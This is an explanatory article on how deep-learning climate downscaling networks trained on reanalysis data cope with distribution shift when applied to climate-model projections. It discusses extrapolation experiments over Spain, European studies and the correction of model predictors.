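# Distribution shift in deep-learning climate downscaling: from reanalysis training data to climate-model projections

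## Why a downscaling network meets unfamiliar data when it leaves reanalysis

Climate downscaling estimates local climate from the output of models too coarse to represent it. A global climate model (GCM) divides the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid and solves the equations for air flow, heat and moisture in each cell over decades or centuries of simulated time. Its cells are usually about 100 km wide, so a ridge and the valley below it share one temperature, and a narrow mountain range such as the Pyrenees is only a cell or two across. Many users need more detail. González-Abad and Gutiérrez (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Methods Suitable for Downscaling Global Climate Projections?*, cite a survey in which about 40% of users wanted projections at 1 km or finer.

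One way to add detail is to run a second physics-based simulation inside the first. A regional climate model (RCM) covers a limited area with cells of roughly 10 to 50 km and takes the weather at its edges from the GCM that drives it. Slopes and coastlines then have a proper influence on the simulated weather, but at a price. Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues (2026), in *CORDEX-ML-Bench*, estimate that doubling an RCM's resolution can raise its computing cost about tenfold. (CORDEX is the international programme that coordinates regional simulations; the benchmark compares machine-learning alternatives to them.)

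Statistical downscaling requires less computation. It uses many past examples to estimate the relation between coarse atmospheric fields (the predictors) and a local variable such as daily maximum temperature (the predictand). Rampal, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX*, date the rapid growth of machine-learning work in this area to 2017, when researchers began to adopt deep neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple functions with adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights to bring the network's output as close as possible to the examples.

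Two designs, DeepESD and the U-Net, dominated the studies that González-Abad and Gutiérrez reviewed in 2024. DeepESD passes the predictor maps through three convolutional layers, which extract spatial patterns, and then through a dense layer with separate weights for every point of the output grid. The U-Net usually has only convolutional layers. Its encoder condenses the maps in stages, its decoder expands them to the fine grid, and the same weights apply at every location.

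### From training to projection

A downscaling network is trained on pairs, each matching a coarse picture of the atmosphere on a past day with a record of that day's local weather. The local record comes from weather stations, often as a gridded map that interpolates between them. The coarse picture usually comes from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that a forecasting centre makes by running one modern forecast model through the historical period and repeatedly correcting it with observations. The most common choice is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It covers the globe from 1940 to the present on a grid of about 31 km. Because a reanalysis follows the observations, its atmosphere for 14 July 1995 is a good estimate of the real atmosphere on that date, so it can be paired with the station readings from that date.

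Perfect prognosis means training on such pairs and then applying the trained network to the same predictors from a climate model. The name reflects the assumption that the climate model's predictors are as good as those from reanalysis.

González-Abad and Gutiérrez followed the standard sequence over mainland Spain. They took 13 daily fields from ERA5: temperature, humidity and two wind components at three heights (pressure levels of 850, 700 and 500 hPa, or very roughly 1.5, 3 and 5.5 km), plus sea-level pressure. They averaged these onto a 1.5° grid, close to a GCM's own, and rescaled each field at each grid point to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The networks predicted daily rainfall and minimum and maximum temperature on a 5 km grid that draws on more than 2,000 stations. They were trained on 1980–2010 and checked on 2011–2020. González-Abad and Gutiérrez then fixed the weights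 and replaced the ERA5 fields with the same 13 fields from GCMs, corrected for monthly mean and variance. With these inputs, they ran the networks through a historical simulation and a high-emission future to 2100.

The last step gives no warning when the inputs are unfamiliar. A trained network is a fixed function that returns a complete and often realistic-looking temperature map for any numbers it receives, including combinations that did not occur on any day between 1980 and 2010.

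### What has to hold for the projection to be valid

Climate scientists worked out the conditions long before anyone used deep networks. The IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001 contains the classic list. (The IPCC, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is the United Nations body that assesses climate research.)

The GCM has to simulate the predictors realistically, so perfect prognosis draws mainly on the free atmosphere, a kilometre or more above the ground. GCMs reproduce temperature and pressure patterns at height better than they reproduce rainfall, which depends on terrain and on storms smaller than a grid cell. González-Abad, Baño-Medina and Heredia Cachá (2023), in *On the use of Deep Generative Models for "Perfect" Prognosis Climate Downscaling*, object to networks that simply sharpen coarse surface maps because GCMs do not represent surface variables well.

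The predictors also have to be strongly related to the local variable and carry the full warming signal. A statistical model whose only input is the pressure pattern will project no warming if the air heats up but the winds stay the same. The choice of predictors can even determine the sign of a projected change. *Linking Global to Regional Climate Change*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 assessment, cites work in which models that differed only in their predictors could perform similarly in the present climate but project opposite changes in rainfall.

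These demands can conflict. In a European comparison reviewed in the same chapter, only the methods that used surface temperature as a predictor reproduced observed temperature trends. Surface temperature is closely related to the predictand and carries the warming signal, but GCMs simulate surface fields less reliably than fields higher in the atmosphere.

Lastly, the relation between predictors and local weather has to stay the same as the climate changes. This stationarity assumption cannot be proven in advance because, as the IPCC pointed out in 2001, a proof would need observations that already cover every future state of the predictors. The IPCC also warned that a predictor may appear unimportant under present conditions and become significant later. Training on past data would not teach a network to give such a predictor much weight.

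### Two shifts

Distribution shift occurs when the data a model runs on differ statistically from the data it was trained on. Perfect prognosis involves two such shifts. The reanalysis-to-model shift is the difference between reanalysis and GCM predictors for the same historical period. The present-to-future shift is the change in the predictors as the simulated climate warms. Only the first applies when a network downscales a GCM's fields for 1990, but both apply when it downscales fields for 2090.

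The simplest part of the shift from reanalysis to a climate model is an error in the mean. Suppose a GCM's July air over Spain is 2 °C warmer than ERA5's in the same decades. The network will turn this into hotter local afternoons, although the error has nothing to do with climate change. A GCM can also have the right mean but the wrong spread, so that its hot and cold spells are too strong or too weak.

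Year-to-year variability is harder to get right, because it depends on large-scale weather patterns such as blocking, in which a stationary high-pressure system diverts passing storms for days or weeks. Blocking brings cold in winter and heat and drought in summer, so it helps make one year differ from another. The IPCC found in 2021 that the newest generation of GCMs still had long-standing errors in blocking, although they simulated its location better than before. A GCM that produces too few blocked seasons will tend to produce years that are too alike, even if its long-term average is correct.

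GCM fields also have less fine detail than reanalysis, even after both are interpolated to a common grid. *SerpentFlow* (2026), a paper on generating fine-scale wind fields, reports that even at the same resolution, the GCM's winds are smoother than ERA5's and correlated over longer distances. Terrain is clearly visible in ERA5's correlation maps but not in the GCM's, which are too smooth. Convolutional layers respond to local contrasts, so a network trained on ERA5 may respond differently to the smoother GCM fields.

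Researchers commonly adjust the GCM predictors before use. *Using Explainability to Inform Statistical Downscaling Based on Deep Learning* (2023), for example, adjusts their monthly mean and variance while preserving the GCM's own trend. This adjustment can do little to correct missing blocking or overly smooth fields. According to the IPCC's 2021 chapter, no such adjustment can repair a basic misrepresentation of the large-scale circulation.

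The present-to-future shift arises inside the GCM. Warming moves the whole distribution of temperature and humidity upward and changes how often extremes occur. It also creates conditions with no counterpart in the training years, which *Domain-Adaptive Climate Downscaling Under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Wang, Yadav and Ganguly, 2026) calls no-analogue states. Some of these are hotter than any past day. Others are unfamiliar combinations, because climate change alters the relations between variables and between levels of the atmosphere within a GCM (*Artificial intelligence and downscaling global climate model future projections*, 2026). A day in 2090 may have a temperature, a humidity and a wind that each occurred in the training period, but never together.

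Prediction for inputs outside the training range is extrapolation. The analogue method, an old technique, fails at this most plainly. It searches the archive for the past day most similar to the simulated one and returns that day's local weather. In its standard form it cannot return a temperature higher than any in its archive, so it inherently underestimates future warming, as the IPCC notes. A neural network has no such fixed upper limit, and its predictions beyond the training range depend on its design and weights.

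The two shifts also interact. A correction calibrated on the historical period assumes that the GCM's errors stay constant as the climate warms. Some studies in the 2021 assessment found that errors in circulation and the water cycle were roughly constant, while others found that regional temperature errors may depend on soil moisture and on how much sunlight the ground reflects. If a GCM were 1 °C too warm over moist ground but 3 °C too warm over parched ground, a correction of 1 °C would leave an error of 2 °C in the future predictors, where it would look like extra warming.

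### When the relation between inputs and local weather changes

So far the inputs have changed. The relation that the network learned may change as well, and the distinction is easiest to state with probabilities. Let *x* be the coarse predictors and *y* the local temperature. Their joint distribution factors into two parts:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*), which describes how often each atmospheric state occurs. Conditional shift, also called concept shift or concept drift, is a change in P(*y* | *x*), which describes the local temperatures that go with a given state. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark on the exchange of carbon and water between land and air, measures the two separately because they expose different weaknesses in a model.

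Soil drying is a physical example. When sunlight falls on moist ground, much of its energy goes into evaporating water. When the soil is dry, more of the energy heats the air. If two July days have identical temperature, humidity and wind from 1.5 km upward, but one falls in a summer with moist soil and the other after months of drought, the afternoon at ground level will be hotter on the second day. If droughts become more frequent, the average local temperature for the same *x* rises, and a network trained on the moister past will underestimate it.

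*Concept drift of simple forecast models as a diagnostic* (2025) cites research finding that feedbacks between soil moisture and temperature have already amplified and prolonged European summer heatwaves, and that the regions of strong coupling between land and air have shifted with warming. The study trains simple statistical models on different eras of ERA5, runs them all on the same recent period, and uses differences in their skill as evidence that the underlying relations have changed.

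Whether a change is a covariate shift or a conditional shift depends partly on the network's inputs. If soil moisture were among the predictors, drier soil would be a change in the inputs, and the network might have learned its effect from past droughts. But perfect-prognosis networks usually receive no soil variable, and most treat each day separately. In their CORDEX review, Rampal and colleagues warn that networks without memory of earlier conditions may perform worse in persistent heatwaves and droughts, where the state of the soil or snowpack matters. Correcting the GCM's temperature or wind cannot supply this missing information.

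### Why nobody can score a projection day by day

In the reanalysis period, a researcher can compare the network's map for each date with the observed map and compute an average error. This is impossible with GCM predictors, even for past dates, because a GCM is given the historical concentrations of greenhouse gases and other outside influences but not the observed weather. Small differences in its starting state grow until its sequence of storms and calm spells is unrelated to the real one. The day it labels 14 July 1995 is a plausible July day in the climate of the 1990s, not an estimate of the weather on that date, so station readings from that date can't be used to check it.

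Studies that connect GCMs with ERA5 therefore compare distributions, which they can do only for the historical period. *Generalizable Neural Downscaling of Earth System Model Wind Fields* (2026) tests for consistency in long-term statistics, and *Generative Unsupervised Downscaling of Climate Models via Domain Alignment* (2026) attributes the mismatch between its GCM and ERA5 wind maps to the lack of alignment in time. Long averages do not fully solve the problem because, according to the IPCC, natural fluctuations are so strong at regional scale that an observed trend and a trend from a single simulation would agree only by chance, even over several decades.

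Testing a network against ERA5 in a held-out decade is still useful, since a network that fails there is unlikely to succeed elsewhere. But this test includes no GCM predictors and very little warming. González-Abad and Gutiérrez were concerned that some of the problems in their projections had not appeared in the standard evaluation against observations.

### The climate-change signal, TXx and TNn

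The quantity that most studies examine instead is the climate-change signal. For any statistic *M*, such as the mean summer temperature, it is

Δ*M* = *M*(future) − *M*(historical)

with both values from the same simulation chain, that is, from the same GCM and the same network. For rainfall, researchers usually divide the difference by the historical value and report a percentage.

The subtraction removes any error that is equal in both periods. If a network gives an average hottest day of 38 °C for 1981–2000 and 41 °C for 2041–2060, the signal is 3 °C, even if the true historical figure was 36 °C. An error that grows with temperature remains after the subtraction, and the shifts described above can produce such an error. Subtracting station observations from a downscaled future would be a mistake, because the result would mix the GCM's historical bias with the warming.

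Studies of temperature extremes often use two indices, TXx and TNn. TXx is the highest daily maximum temperature of the year, in effect the hottest afternoon, and TNn is the lowest daily minimum, usually the coldest night. Researchers compute both at each grid point for every year, then average them over a period, often 20 or 30 years. The signal in each index is the change in this average.

### Why rare extremes are more exposed than averages

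Uniform warming can push the hottest days into conditions that are rare in the training data while average days stay within well-sampled ones. If a predictor such as summer air temperature follows a bell curve, thirty summers (2,760 days) contain about 63 days more than two standard deviations above the mean and only about four more than three above. If the climate then warms by one standard deviation, about 63 days in thirty future summers will pass the old three-deviation mark, where the training data held about four examples. The average day warms by the same amount but moves into a range with hundreds of examples.

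An error in the GCM's spread has a similar effect without any warming. If the simulated standard deviation is 20% too large and the mean is unchanged, about 17 days pass the three-standard-deviation mark instead of four.

TXx and TNn consist entirely of such days. Thirty years of training data contain almost 11,000 days at each location, and only 30 of them set the value of TXx. Networks are also usually trained to minimise the mean squared error. The same large-scale state can accompany many local temperatures, depending on cloud, soil and local winds, and the output that minimises the squared error is their average. González-Abad and colleagues explain that this leads to an underestimate of extremes wherever the predictors lack information. If the underestimate stays constant, it cancels in the climate-change signal. It may not stay constant as soils dry, because dry ground matters most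 on the hottest days.

Sparse data also leave the network's behaviour poorly constrained at the edge of its range. González-Abad and Gutiérrez trained every network seven times from different random starting weights. The projected changes differed much more among the seven copies for the extreme indices than for the means, and most for TXx. In their 2026 review, Rampal and colleagues cite promising results for events more intense than any in the training data, but also clear failures, and they consider the evidence too limited for a general conclusion.

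### Pseudo-reality and emulators

Observations of the future do not exist, so researchers use simulated ones. In a pseudo-reality test, an RCM simulation stands in for observations. The network trains on the simulation's historical years and then downscales its future years, for which the simulation provides the "true" local temperatures. The IPCC proposed this kind of test in 2001, and *The Stationarity Assumption in Statistical Downscaling*, from the United States Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), describes the laboratory's own version, called the "perfect model" design.

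Such a test can use perfect or imperfect predictors. Perfect predictors are the RCM's own fields averaged onto a coarse grid, so they match the local temperatures day by day. Imperfect predictors are the raw fields of the GCM that drives the RCM, which differ somewhat from the RCM's large-scale weather, as they would in a real application. Good results with perfect predictors are not enough to show that a network is fit for use with a GCM.

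An emulator is a network trained to reproduce the output of an RCM instead of observations. Its training data can include simulated future years, so its training range can cover much of the warming that perfect prognosis must extrapolate to. But it inherits the RCM's physical biases. It may also lose skill when its predictors come from a GCM other than the one used to produce its training data. Researchers call the ability to keep that skill transferability.

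## One predictor over Spain: how regression methods behave outside their training range

A model with a single input has only two edges to its training range, one cold and one warm, so its behaviour beyond them is easy to calculate and plot. In *A critical view on the suitability of machine learning techniques*, Hernanz, García-Valero and two colleagues (2022) used this case to warn other downscaling researchers about extrapolation. All four worked at the Spanish Meteorological Agency (AEMET), which produces Spain's downscaled projections. They worried that many evaluations tested machine learning only on the historical climate, where it scored well, and not on the much warmer conditions of a projection.

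Their predictor was the daily mean temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, from ERA-Interim, the predecessor of ERA5. They used it to predict the daily maximum temperature near the ground, taken from an AEMET grid of 16,156 points about 5 km apart that draws on 1,800 stations. Both datasets covered 1980 to 2016. They interpolated the coarse temperatures to each grid point and standardised them there, so that 0 is an average day and 1 is a day one standard deviation warmer.

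The study compared four methods. Linear regression fits a straight line. Two neural networks differed only in their activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. One used the rectified linear unit (ReLU) and the other the logistic function. The fourth method, a support vector machine, predicts from the similarity between a new day and selected training days.

### Three ways to split the same days

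Each experiment used 8,110 days for training and 5,405 for testing. In the first, Hernanz and colleagues divided the days at random, so the test days covered the same range as the training days. In the second, they trained only on days below the 60th percentile of upper-air temperature and tested on all the warmer ones. In the third, they split the days at random and then raised the test days' predictors by 0.5 to 4 standard deviations. No observations exist for these artificially warmed days, so the researchers used the linear regression's predictions as the correct answers.

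For the first two experiments, the table gives the root mean square error averaged over Spain. For the third, it gives the upper end of the increase in error relative to the first experiment.

| Method | Random split | Trained below 60th percentile | Shift +0.5 | Shift +1 | Shift +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2.58 °C | 3.29 °C | not scored | not scored | not scored |
| ReLU network | 2.51 °C | 6.06 °C | up to 6% | up to 19% | up to 53% |
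| Logistic network | 2.49 °C | 7.66 °C | about 20% | up to 63% | up to 263% |
| Support vector machine | 2.51 °C | 5.52 °C | about 20% | up to 147% | up to 775% |

With a random split, the four methods performed almost equally well, with the three machine-learning methods slightly ahead. Without overlap, the linear regression's error rose by 28%, while the errors of the other three at least doubled, a difference that could not have been predicted from the random-split results.

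The small shifts matter most for climate projections. The standard deviation here covers all days of the year, so one unit amounts to several degrees, and a shift of 4 is far more warming than any scenario projects. At +0.5, no more than 3% of test days at any grid point lay outside the training range, yet the errors of the logistic network and the support vector machine rose by up to about 20%. Either the predictions for those few days were very wrong, or the two methods were already unreliable at the hot end of the training range, where days are sparse. An increase of 20% would be easier to overlook than one of 775%, which on a base of 2.5 °C means an error of about 22 °C.

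### Why each method continues as it does

Beyond the data, each method's behaviour follows from its formula. A network with one input and one layer of hidden units computes

*f*(*x*) = *c* + Σ *vᵢ* *h*(*wᵢx* + *bᵢ*)

where *h* is the activation function and training sets the numbers *c*, *vᵢ*, *wᵢ* and *bᵢ*.

For the ReLU, *h*(*z*) is 0 when *z* is negative and *z* when *z* is positive. Each unit is flat on one side of a breakpoint and sloped on the other, so the sum of the units is a series of connected straight segments. Beyond the last breakpoint, the slope stays constant. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that ReLU networks of any depth approach a straight line far from the origin.

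That result alone does not establish how far outside the training range a network's predictions become linear. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this happens almost immediately. Straight lines fitted to their networks' predictions outside the training range explained more than 99% of the variation. The paper also proves a rate of convergence to a line for very wide networks with one hidden layer, and *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) contains a version for deeper networks.

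A ReLU network may fit well inside the training range and still continue with the wrong slope outside it. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on *y* = *x*² between −3 and 3. The curve's slope at *x* = 3 is 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly along 6*x* − 9. At *x* = 6 that line gives 27, but the correct value is 36.

The logistic function, *h*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), rises from 0 and levels off at 1. When *x* is very large, every unit with a positive *wᵢ* outputs almost exactly 1 and every unit with a negative *wᵢ* almost exactly 0. The prediction approaches *c* plus the sum of the *vᵢ* that belong to positive weights, and further warming no longer changes it. This limit can differ from the value at the edge of the data. In the same test on *x*², the logistic network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the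 curve had reached only 9 at the edge. A logistic network can thus follow a trend for some distance beyond the data before it flattens.

The support vector machine in the Spanish experiment used a radial kernel, a measure of similarity that shrinks quickly with distance. The manual of the software library that Hernanz and colleagues used, scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, gives the prediction in a form equivalent to

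*f*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *aᵢ* exp(−*γ*(*x* − *xᵢ*)²)

where the *xᵢ* are the selected training days, *γ* controls how fast similarity fades, and *b* is a constant. Far from all training days, every exponential is close to zero and only *b* is left. If *b* is below the temperature that the method gives for the hottest training days, the prediction has to turn around at some point, and hotter air aloft then produces a cooler afternoon at the ground.

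Hernanz and colleagues did not test decision trees, which are common in climate work and extrapolate with a constant value. A tree cuts the training range into intervals and returns one value for each, usually the average of the training days in it. Every input beyond the last cut gets the value of the last interval. For this reason, scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* lists poor extrapolation among the method's disadvantages. A random forest averages many trees, so it has the same limit, which resembles the ceiling of the analogue method.

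### A line fitted between −2 and 2

Suppose that the true relation at some location is exactly linear: the afternoon maximum is 20 + 6*x* °C, where *x* is the standardised upper-air temperature. Training days run from *x* = −2 (8 °C) to *x* = 2 (32 °C). At *x* = 4 the correct answer is 44 °C. The following functions, chosen by hand as plausible results of training, all fit the line reasonably well inside the range:

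- ReLU network: the correct line up to *x* = 1.5, then a slope of 4 instead of 6, because few days lie near the edge to fix the slope.
- Logistic network with one unit: −4 + 48/(1 + 3^(−*x*/2)), which stays within 0.5 °C of the line between −2 and 2.
- Kernel method with two training days, at −2 and 2: 20 + 21.8 [exp(−0.05(*x* − 2)²) − exp(−0.05(*x* + 2)²)], which stays within 0.9 °C.
- Decision tree with intervals half a unit wide. Its last interval, from 1.5 to 2, has an average of 30.5 °C.

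| Method | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 | *x* = 4 | Much larger *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relation | 32.0 | 38.0 | 44.0 | rises 6 °C per unit |
| Linear regression | 32.0 | 38.0 | 44.0 | rises 6 °C per unit |
| ReLU network | 31.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | rises 4 °C per unit |
| Logistic network | 32.0 | 36.3 | 39.2 | approaches 44 °C |
| Kernel method | 32.0 | 34.5 | 34.2 | falls back to 20 °C |
| Decision tree | 30.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 | stays at 30.5 °C |

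The ReLU network's error is 1 °C at the edge of the training range and 5 °C at *x* = 4. It is no better than the logistic network up to *x* = 4 and better only beyond that point. The kernel method's prediction peaks at just under 35 °C between *x* = 3 and *x* = 4 and then falls.

The table also shows the climate-change signal each method produces. If the hottest day of the year moves from *x* = 2 to *x* = 3, the true change is 6 °C. The ReLU network predicts a change of 4 °C, the logistic network 4.3 °C, the kernel method 2.5 °C and the tree zero.

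A ReLU network is made of straight segments and can represent a straight line exactly, so its 4 °C is not inevitable. Rocha and colleagues use this as a control for their theory, in which a ReLU network can extrapolate correctly at any distance when the true relation consists of straight segments and all its bends lie inside the training data. Xu and colleagues proved a related condition for linear relations. Their networks recovered the line if the training data extended in every direction from the origin, and made much larger errors if some directions were missing.

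With one standardised predictor there are only two directions, colder and warmer than the average day. If upper-air temperature follows a bell curve, the 60th percentile lies just a quarter of a standard deviation above the average. In the no-overlap experiment, the networks therefore had to learn the warm-side slope for the whole summer from a narrow range of mild days. In the shifted experiment, the networks trained on hot days, and the ReLU network did much better than the other two. This fits the theory, although Xu and colleagues' proof covers only very wide networks.

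### Objections to the experiment

The shifted test is partly circular. Hernanz and colleagues scored the three machine-learning methods against the straight line, so the scores measure how far each method departs from linear extrapolation, which is not necessarily how far it departs from the real climate. They left out linear regression because its predictions were the reference. If dry soils make the hottest afternoons hotter than the line predicts, a method that correctly bent upward would have scored worse than one that stayed straight. They justified the linear reference by the high correlation between the two temperatures in the observed range, but that correlation is weak evidence about days hotter than any observed.

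The no-overlap test used real observations throughout, so this objection does not apply to it. However, its split is unrealistic, as its designers acknowledged. The split ignores the calendar, so the methods train mostly on the cooler part of the year and are tested largely on summer. Perfect-prognosis models do not face such a gap, because they train on every hot summer in the record and most days of a warmer climate still resemble some past day. The errors of 5.5 to 7.7 °C show that the methods can fail badly, but they are not estimates of the error in a projection for 2090.

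The two tests cannot be combined into one ranking, because the error reported without overlap is an average over Spain, while the error reported at a shift of +2 is the upper end of a range. Of the three machine-learning methods, the support vector machine had the smallest error without overlap and by far the largest at a shift of +2.

### Fog in the valleys

In the no-overlap test, errors hardly rose in some regions and rose steeply in others. Hernanz and colleagues noted that the worst regions included some of Spain's main valleys, where fog is frequent, especially in winter, and suggested that fog weakens the link between the upper air and the ground.

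Under a winter high-pressure system, cold air collects on the valley floor and fog forms in it. The fog blocks the sun, so the afternoon stays cold while the air 1.5 km up may be mild. On such days the upper-air temperature predicts the local maximum poorly. In summer the sun heats the ground and the air mixes through a deep layer, so the two temperatures rise and fall together.

This may also explain why the flexible methods lost more accuracy than linear regression. Mild air above a foggy valley produces training days with a fairly high *x* and a low maximum, and in the no-overlap split these days are near the warm edge. A flexible method can bend to fit them and then extrapolate the flattened curve into summer, whereas linear regression must fit one slope to all the training days and is less affected by a cluster at one end. Hernanz and colleagues left the fog hypothesis for a future study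 to test. If it is right, part of the error comes from conditional shift, because a single predictor does not distinguish foggy days from sunny ones.

### More predictors and larger networks

Temperature at 850 hPa meets the usual conditions for a perfect-prognosis predictor, but Hernanz and colleagues noted that using it alone is reasonable only where the surface and the free atmosphere are closely linked. A nearly linear problem also leaves nonlinear methods little room to improve on linear regression. In the group's earlier work, the same methods outperformed linear regression with more predictors.

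That advantage did not carry over to a warmer climate. *Evaluation of statistical downscaling methods for climate change projections over Spain* (Hernanz, García-Valero and colleagues, 2021) describes a pseudo-reality test with nine predictors and seven combinations of GCM and RCM. The methods were trained on 1961–1985 and evaluated on 2081–2100 under high emissions. All methods had very small average errors in 1986–2005. By the end of the century, the support vector machine and a related kernel method clearly underestimated summer and autumn temperatures, especially the daily minimum. The neural network also underestimated the minimum, chiefly in autumn. Linear regression reproduced the summer changes in mean maximum and minimum temperature very well. This is stronger evidence than the toy experiment, because the future temperatures came from physics-based simulations rather than a fitted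 line. However, the test covers only seasonal means, and the simulations may be wrong about the hottest days.

Linear regression is not always more accurate outside the training range. *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data* (Hsieh, 2020) compared it with neural networks on six environmental records, including river flow, rainfall and air pollution. The networks were generally better for ordinary inputs and often worse for inputs far from the training data. For the Stave River in Canada, the snowpack in one test winter held 231 mm of water, compared with a training maximum of 64 mm. The networks greatly overestimated the flow that spring. The linear model underestimated it, because deep snow means low flow in cold weather but high flow during a thaw. Hsieh got better results overall by extending each network's predictions linearly beyond its training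 data.

The derivations above apply only partly to deep networks. When inputs have many dimensions, even a network with ReLU units can tend towards a constant output. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The outputs drifted towards the best single guess a model could make without seeing any input, which for a network trained on squared error is the average of the training values. This happened because unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the networks' constant terms came to dominate the output.

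A downscaling network that behaved this way would pull very hot days back towards the local average. This needs testing, because a warmer atmosphere is a very different kind of shift from a rotated digit or a photograph with added noise, and Kang and colleagues found exceptions to the pattern. In *On the limitations of deep learning for statistical downscaling*, Hernanz Lázaro, Correa and colleagues later examined extrapolation in convolutional networks, and a benchmark of forty models has since covered extrapolation in three regions.

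AEMET chose other methods over a neural network for Spain's next set of national projections. In *Evaluación de métodos de regionalización estadística para la generación de proyecciones climáticas*, Correa Guinea, Hernanz Lázaro and Rodríguez Guisado (2023) wrote that a perfect-prognosis model must allow at least moderate extrapolation. For daily maximum and minimum temperature, they selected a hybrid of linear regression and analogues, in which the regression can predict temperatures above that of the hottest day in the archive. For rainfall, they selected extreme gradient boosting, which normally adds up many decision trees, so its predictions have a fixed upper limit.

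## Europe: correcting climate-model predictors before they reach the network

In the one-predictor experiments, every input came from reanalysis, and only the hot days were unlike the training data. When a network downscales a GCM, its inputs also contain the GCM's errors, which affect the simulated past as much as the future. Researchers in Santander, Spain, were the first to apply convolutional networks trained on reanalysis to climate projections for a whole continent. They corrected the GCM's fields before the network received them, and later perfect-prognosis studies of Spain, Iberia and North America did the same.

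### One global model, twenty predictors

Baño-Medina, Manzanas and Gutiérrez (2021), in *On the suitability of deep convolutional neural networks for continental-wide downscaling*, trained their networks on daily data for 1979–2008. The predictors were 20 daily maps from ERA-Interim on a 2° grid: temperature, specific humidity, two wind components and geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure level), each at four levels from 1000 hPa, near the ground, to 500 hPa. The networks predicted temperature and rainfall at 3,259 land points from E-OBS, a 0.5° grid of European station observations. The temperature network had the layout later known as DeepESD.

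They then replaced ERA-Interim with EC-Earth, a European GCM, for 1979–2008 and for 2071–2100 under RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario. For comparison, they built three sets of generalised linear models, an extension of linear regression that also handles rainfall, each with one model per land point. The first set used predictors from the nearest grid cell, the second used the four nearest cells, and the third used the main spatial patterns of the surrounding region.

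### Testing whether the simulated predictors resemble reanalysis

Baño-Medina and colleagues compared EC-Earth's historical predictors with ERA-Interim's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap, across all possible thresholds, between the shares of values below the threshold in the two datasets. A gap too large to be likely by chance indicates that the distributions differ. The researchers ran the test at each grid point for the whole year, for winter and for summer, and mapped the results for temperature at 1000 hPa and humidity at 700 hPa.

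The raw EC-Earth fields differed significantly from ERA-Interim over many regions. Most of the mismatch came from systematic errors, because it shrank greatly after both datasets were converted to standardised anomalies. The whole-year distributions then agreed well, except for humidity in parts of the Mediterranean. Shifting EC-Earth's mean for each calendar month to the reanalysis value before standardising improved the agreement in winter and summer, most of all for winds in southern Europe and for humidity at some levels. A single rescaling for the whole year cannot correct errors that change with the season, since a GCM that is 2 °C too cold in January and 2 °C too warm in July can still have a perfect annual mean.

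With thirty years of daily values in each dataset, the test treats even a gap of less than two percentage points as significant. It also assumes that the values are independent, whereas one day's weather resembles the next, so it rejects too readily. But it compares only one variable at one grid point at a time, so a GCM could pass at every grid point and still combine its winds with the wrong humidity or end its hot spells too early.

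### What the network did to EC-Earth's projection

EC-Earth's own surface temperatures were too low around the Mediterranean. In parts of central and northern Europe, its hottest days were too cool and its coldest days too warm. Downscaling removed nearly all of the error in the mean and in the 98th percentile, the value that only the hottest 2% of days exceed. The linear models left the coldest days too warm in Scandinavia, where EC-Earth's errors were largest, and the network corrected most of this error.

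EC-Earth projected that mean temperature would rise by up to 5 °C by the end of the century, with larger increases on the coldest days in the north and the hottest days in the south. The network largely preserved these changes. The linear models reduced the warming in small areas of central and northern Europe, mainly on cold days. They also exaggerated EC-Earth's changes in rainfall, by up to 20% for the average amount on wet days and up to 40% for the 98th percentile.

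The logarithmic link in the linear models for rainfall amount may explain why the rainfall result seems to conflict with the Spanish experiments, in which linear regression extrapolated best. These models predict the logarithm of the amount, so each extra unit of humidity multiplies the predicted rain instead of adding to it, and a warmer, moister atmosphere can push such a model far beyond its training range. Baño-Medina and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they knew of no physical mechanism that would justify the larger changes.

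They judged extrapolation sound if the result stayed close to the raw GCM. They reasoned that mountains and coasts may alter a projected change locally, but that downscaling should not alter it much over a large region without a physical reason. This test catches gross failures but cannot show that a projection is right, because simple interpolation of the GCM's surface temperature would score almost perfectly even if the GCM's surface responded wrongly to warming. The evidence also came from one run of one GCM.

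### The signal-preserving adjustment

Shifting the monthly mean leaves errors in the spread, so later studies usually adjust both. González-Abad and Gutiérrez give the formula for their Spanish projections. It applies to one predictor at one grid point in one calendar month *m*:

*x′* = (*x* − Δ − μₕ) / σₕ × σₑ + μₑ + Δ, with Δ = μ_f − μₕ

Here *x* is the GCM's value on a future day. The GCM's historical mean and standard deviation for that month are μₕ and σₕ, and those of the reanalysis are μₑ and σₑ. The GCM's mean in the future period is μ_f, so Δ is the GCM's warming. The formula subtracts the warming, expresses the result as a number of standard deviations from the GCM's historical mean, rescales it with μₑ and σₑ, and adds the warming back. For historical days Δ is zero.

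Suppose the predictor is an upper-air temperature with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C in the reanalysis. The GCM's simulation of the past is too cold and too variable, with a mean of 7 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C. In its projection, the mean rises by 3 °C and the standard deviation stays the same. The table shows a hot day two standard deviations above the mean of its own period and a cold day two standard deviations below it.

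| | Mean | Spread | Hot day | Cold day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis, past | 10 | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| GCM, past, raw | 7 | 5 | 17 | −3 |
| GCM, past, adjusted | 10 | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| GCM, future, raw | 10 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
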